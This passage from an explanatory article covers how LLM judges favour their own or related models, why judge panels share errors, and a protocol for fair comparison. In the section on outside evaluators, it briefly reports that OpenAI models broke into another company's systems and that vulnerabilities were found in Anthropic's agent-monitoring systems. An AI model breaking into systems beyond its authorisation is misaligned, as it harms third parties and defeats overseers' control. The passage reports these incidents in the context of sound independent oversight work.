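The subtraction doesn't seem to remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their definition includes every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer designated once, so the second percentage is half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. It would be the same whatever style the judge liked. A judge that likes bullet points and also writes them would therefore still appear to favour itself.

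The pairs are also only roughly equal. The two reference models' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the threshold for calling two answers equal. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time.

The researchers replaced the judge's single verdict with five. The judge chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the winner. This makes it harder for one attractive feature, such as familiar formatting, to determine the result. Across four strongly biased judges, the bias fell by 31.5% on average, but much of that came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three averaged only about 19%. LongCat's remaining bias, about nine points, was still above the level the researchers consider large. Asking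 the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

Narrower questions are cheap to try, since they need only a new prompt, but they too are likely to leave shared mistakes in place.

### Agreement is not accuracy

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement between judges as a substitute for human ratings. The method, also called UDA, starts from Elo ratings, the chess-style scores that rise with each win and fall with each loss. A small neural network adjusts how much each verdict changes the ratings. Its inputs include how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same question. Training moves every judge's ratings towards the average of ten judges.

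On 100 new prompts, UDA reduced the spread between judges' ratings by 63% and raised individual judges' average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. But the plain average of the ten judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so a laboratory that can run all ten would do better to average their ratings.

A further experiment showed that measuring only agreement between judges can favor a worse method. The researchers retrained the network without the information about the judge's own answer. The judges then agreed slightly more than under the full method, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, worse than with no correction.

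Moving judges towards their consensus can remove only the errors on which they differ. Suppose three judges misrate a model by +6, +4 and −1 points, so the average error is +3. If all three adopt the average rating, their disagreement disappears and the total size of their errors falls from 11 to 9. But the average error is still +3, and the third judge, who was nearly right, is now off by 3 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a bias that most judges share. Yang's equal-quality pairs carry the same risk on a smaller scale, because a preference that GPT-5 and Gemini share counts as the truth.

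### Panels balanced by family

A panel of judges can cancel favouritism if its members favour different candidates. Suppose family A's judge adds eight points to A's win rate against B, family B's judge adds four to B's, and two other judges are neutral. The average of the four overstates A's win rate by (8 − 4)/4, or one point, instead of eight. Apartsin and Aperstein design their panels on this principle and report that the mix of families matters more than the number of judges.

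Relying on judges from a single model family can change many verdicts. Awuni and colleagues found that their Qwen judge alone disagreed with the balanced panel on 22.1% of comparisons, and their Gemma judge alone on 58.3%. Gemma's tendency to choose whichever answer came first probably explains most of its disagreement.

Balancing judges works less well against preference leakage, because there may be no judge with an opposite bias. In the earlier example of methods X and Y, judge J wrote Y's training data and raised Y's win rate from 48% to 53%. Adding three neutral judges would lower the average to 49.25%, so X would win again, but leaving J out would give the correct figure of 48%. Excluding related judges is therefore better than balancing them when comparing training methods.

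### Why nine judges can be worth two

Even without favouritism, judges may make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of questions. The table shows how often the majority is wrong in two cases. In the first, the judges' errors are independent. In the second, every judge is wrong on the same difficult 10% of questions, and their remaining errors are independent.

| Number of judges | Independent errors | Half of each judge's errors shared | Effective number of judges in the shared case |
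|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 1.6 |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% | 2.0 |

In the shared case, no number of judges can bring the error below 10%. The last column uses a formula from survey statistics,

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance v, the average over k judges has variance v × (1 + (k − 1) × φ)/k, while the average over n independent judges has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives n. In the example φ is 0.44, so nine judges are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two.

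*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation among real judges. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two answers. For the first three datasets, their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people.

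| Dataset | Panel's accuracy (%) | Best single judge (%) | Predicted if errors were independent (%) | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 1.99 |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these questions are ambiguous, so the human majority's answer isn't always the only reasonable one. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

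Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. Kohli kept only the best judge from each model family, and the seven that remained were worth 1.93 independent judges. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar pair. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges, or combining votes in other standard ways, hardly helped either.

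Panels are still useful, because a laboratory can identify the best judge only if it already knows the answers, and on MNLI the panel was about 4.5 points more accurate than its average member. Kohli measured shared errors, while Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's preference for its own family. Mixing families can cancel much of that preference but do almost nothing about shared errors. A developer should treat agreement among nine judges that method Y is better more like two opinions than nine.

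### A second model that checks the first

Judges can also work in sequence. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which a second model reads the first model's reasoning and answer before giving the final verdict. They expected a model from another family to catch errors that models from the same family as the first would miss. They gave Qwen2.5-72B factual questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people had chosen a particular wrong answer, and then had other models check its work. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

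| Misleading cue | Qwen alone | Kimi-K2.5 alone | Qwen, checked by Kimi | Qwen, checked by GPT-4o | Qwen, checked by GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the majority thinks | 83.0 | 87.5 | 40.0 | 88.7 | 57.5 |
| What experts recommend | 66.5 | 82.0 | 50.0 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| An irrelevant detail | 95.5 | 97.0 | 80.5 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| What the user believes | 65.5 | 88.0 | 71.5 | 64.0 | 89.0 |

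The effect of using a checker from another family ranged from very helpful to very harmful. Kimi was the best model on its own for three of the four cues, yet when it checked Qwen's answers about majority opinion, accuracy fell to less than half of what either model achieved alone. A model's own resistance to bias was therefore a poor basis for choosing it as a checker.

Wang and colleagues therefore choose the checker separately for each type of cue, using a set of test questions. This gave 88.4% accuracy on the remaining questions, compared with 80.5% for Qwen alone. But Kimi alone averaged 88.6% over all the questions, so anyone who can replace Qwen could get about the same result without a second model. The method makes more sense when a company can't change its judge.

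The experiment also provides only weak evidence that the checker should come from a different family. In the only same-family test, Qwen's large model checked a much smaller Qwen model, while the other checkers all reviewed the large one. None of the cues concerned authorship, and it is still unknown whether a second model would correct a judge's preference for its own answers or for students trained on its data.

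### Outside evaluators

These remedies all assume that the people running the comparison want an accurate result and report everything relevant. Outsiders can check this only if they have access to the developer's records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, including to internal systems, staff and documents.

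The first two cases were small. In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had broken into another company's systems. The investigators could not query the model involved, and there were so many records that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Neither assessment examined a comparison of training methods.

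Since then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Much is still undecided, including what evaluators may examine, how long they stay and what they may publish. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and only a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive information. They also say evaluators should state whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

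With this kind of access, outsiders could check several things that a published score doesn't show. They could count how many versions of each method the developer tried, including the failures, and compare how much tuning each method received. They could trace which models wrote the training data and check whether the judge was related to them. They could also have another company's model score the saved transcripts. A developer could still prevent some of these checks by leaving training records out of the agreed scope. Even with access, evaluators who rely on the developer's own model to read the records may inherit its mistakes.

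### A protocol for comparing two methods

The laboratory choosing between method X, trained on human-written answers, and method Y, trained on J's, could combine the better-supported remedies as follows.

1. Match the training runs. The laboratory starts both methods from the same base model, with the same prompts, number of examples, computation and number of tuning attempts. It trains each method with five random seeds and decides in advance what result would make it choose one.

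2. Begin with checkable tasks. Programs score mathematics, code and simple instructions, accepting answers in both a strict and a flexible format. The laboratory tests the models as they are, without extra practice, because it wants to know what each method delivers. If these tasks cover the intended use, it may not need a judge at all.

3. Choose unrelated judges. For open-ended requests, three models judge the answers without names and in both orders. They should come from companies whose models did not write either method's data, directly or through another model. The laboratory reports how often each judge reverses its verdict when the order changes. If the judges are open models, it also records how predictable they find each method's answers, as Awuni and colleagues advise, because a large difference is a warning of possible bias. J judges the same answers, but only to measure the effect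 of using it.

4. Collect human labels on a sample. The laboratory has 5,000 prompts, and people who don't know which method produced which answer compare the answers to 1,000 of them. At the price Dubois and colleagues paid in 2023, one label for each would cost about $300. These labels can correct the judges' result:

   corrected win rate = judges' rate on the other 4,000 + (human rate − judges' rate on the labelled 1,000).

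5. Use the held-out test once. After choosing a method, the laboratory retrains both with new seeds, compares them on a held-out test from a different source and reports the result.

6. Report how the ranking changes with the judge. The table shows what the laboratory might find.

| Who compared the answers | Y's win rate against X |
|---|---|
| Judge A | 48% |
| Judge B | 50% |
| Judge C | 49% |
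| Majority of A, B and C | 49% |
| J, which wrote Y's training data | 54% |
| Human raters, on 1,000 prompts | 47% |

If the majority of A, B and C also gives Y 49% on the labelled prompts, the corrected win rate is 49 + (47 − 49), or 47%. Assuming the panel agrees with people on 80% of prompts, the margin of error is about 3.2 points. The human labels alone have a margin of 3.1 points, so the 4,000 additional machine verdicts add no precision. At 90% agreement, the margin would shrink to 2.5 points. Luck in training adds uncertainty, which the laboratory can estimate from the differences between the five pairs of runs.

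The human labels are more useful for detecting J's bias. If J also gives Y 54% on the labelled prompts, it overrates Y by seven points compared with people, with a margin of error of about 2.8, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. The laboratory has no good reason to adopt Y, but the case for X is weaker than 53 to 47 suggests, because the margin of error just includes a tie. If the checkable tasks and the held-out test don't separate the methods either, the laboratory should report that it could not rank them and choose the cheaper one.
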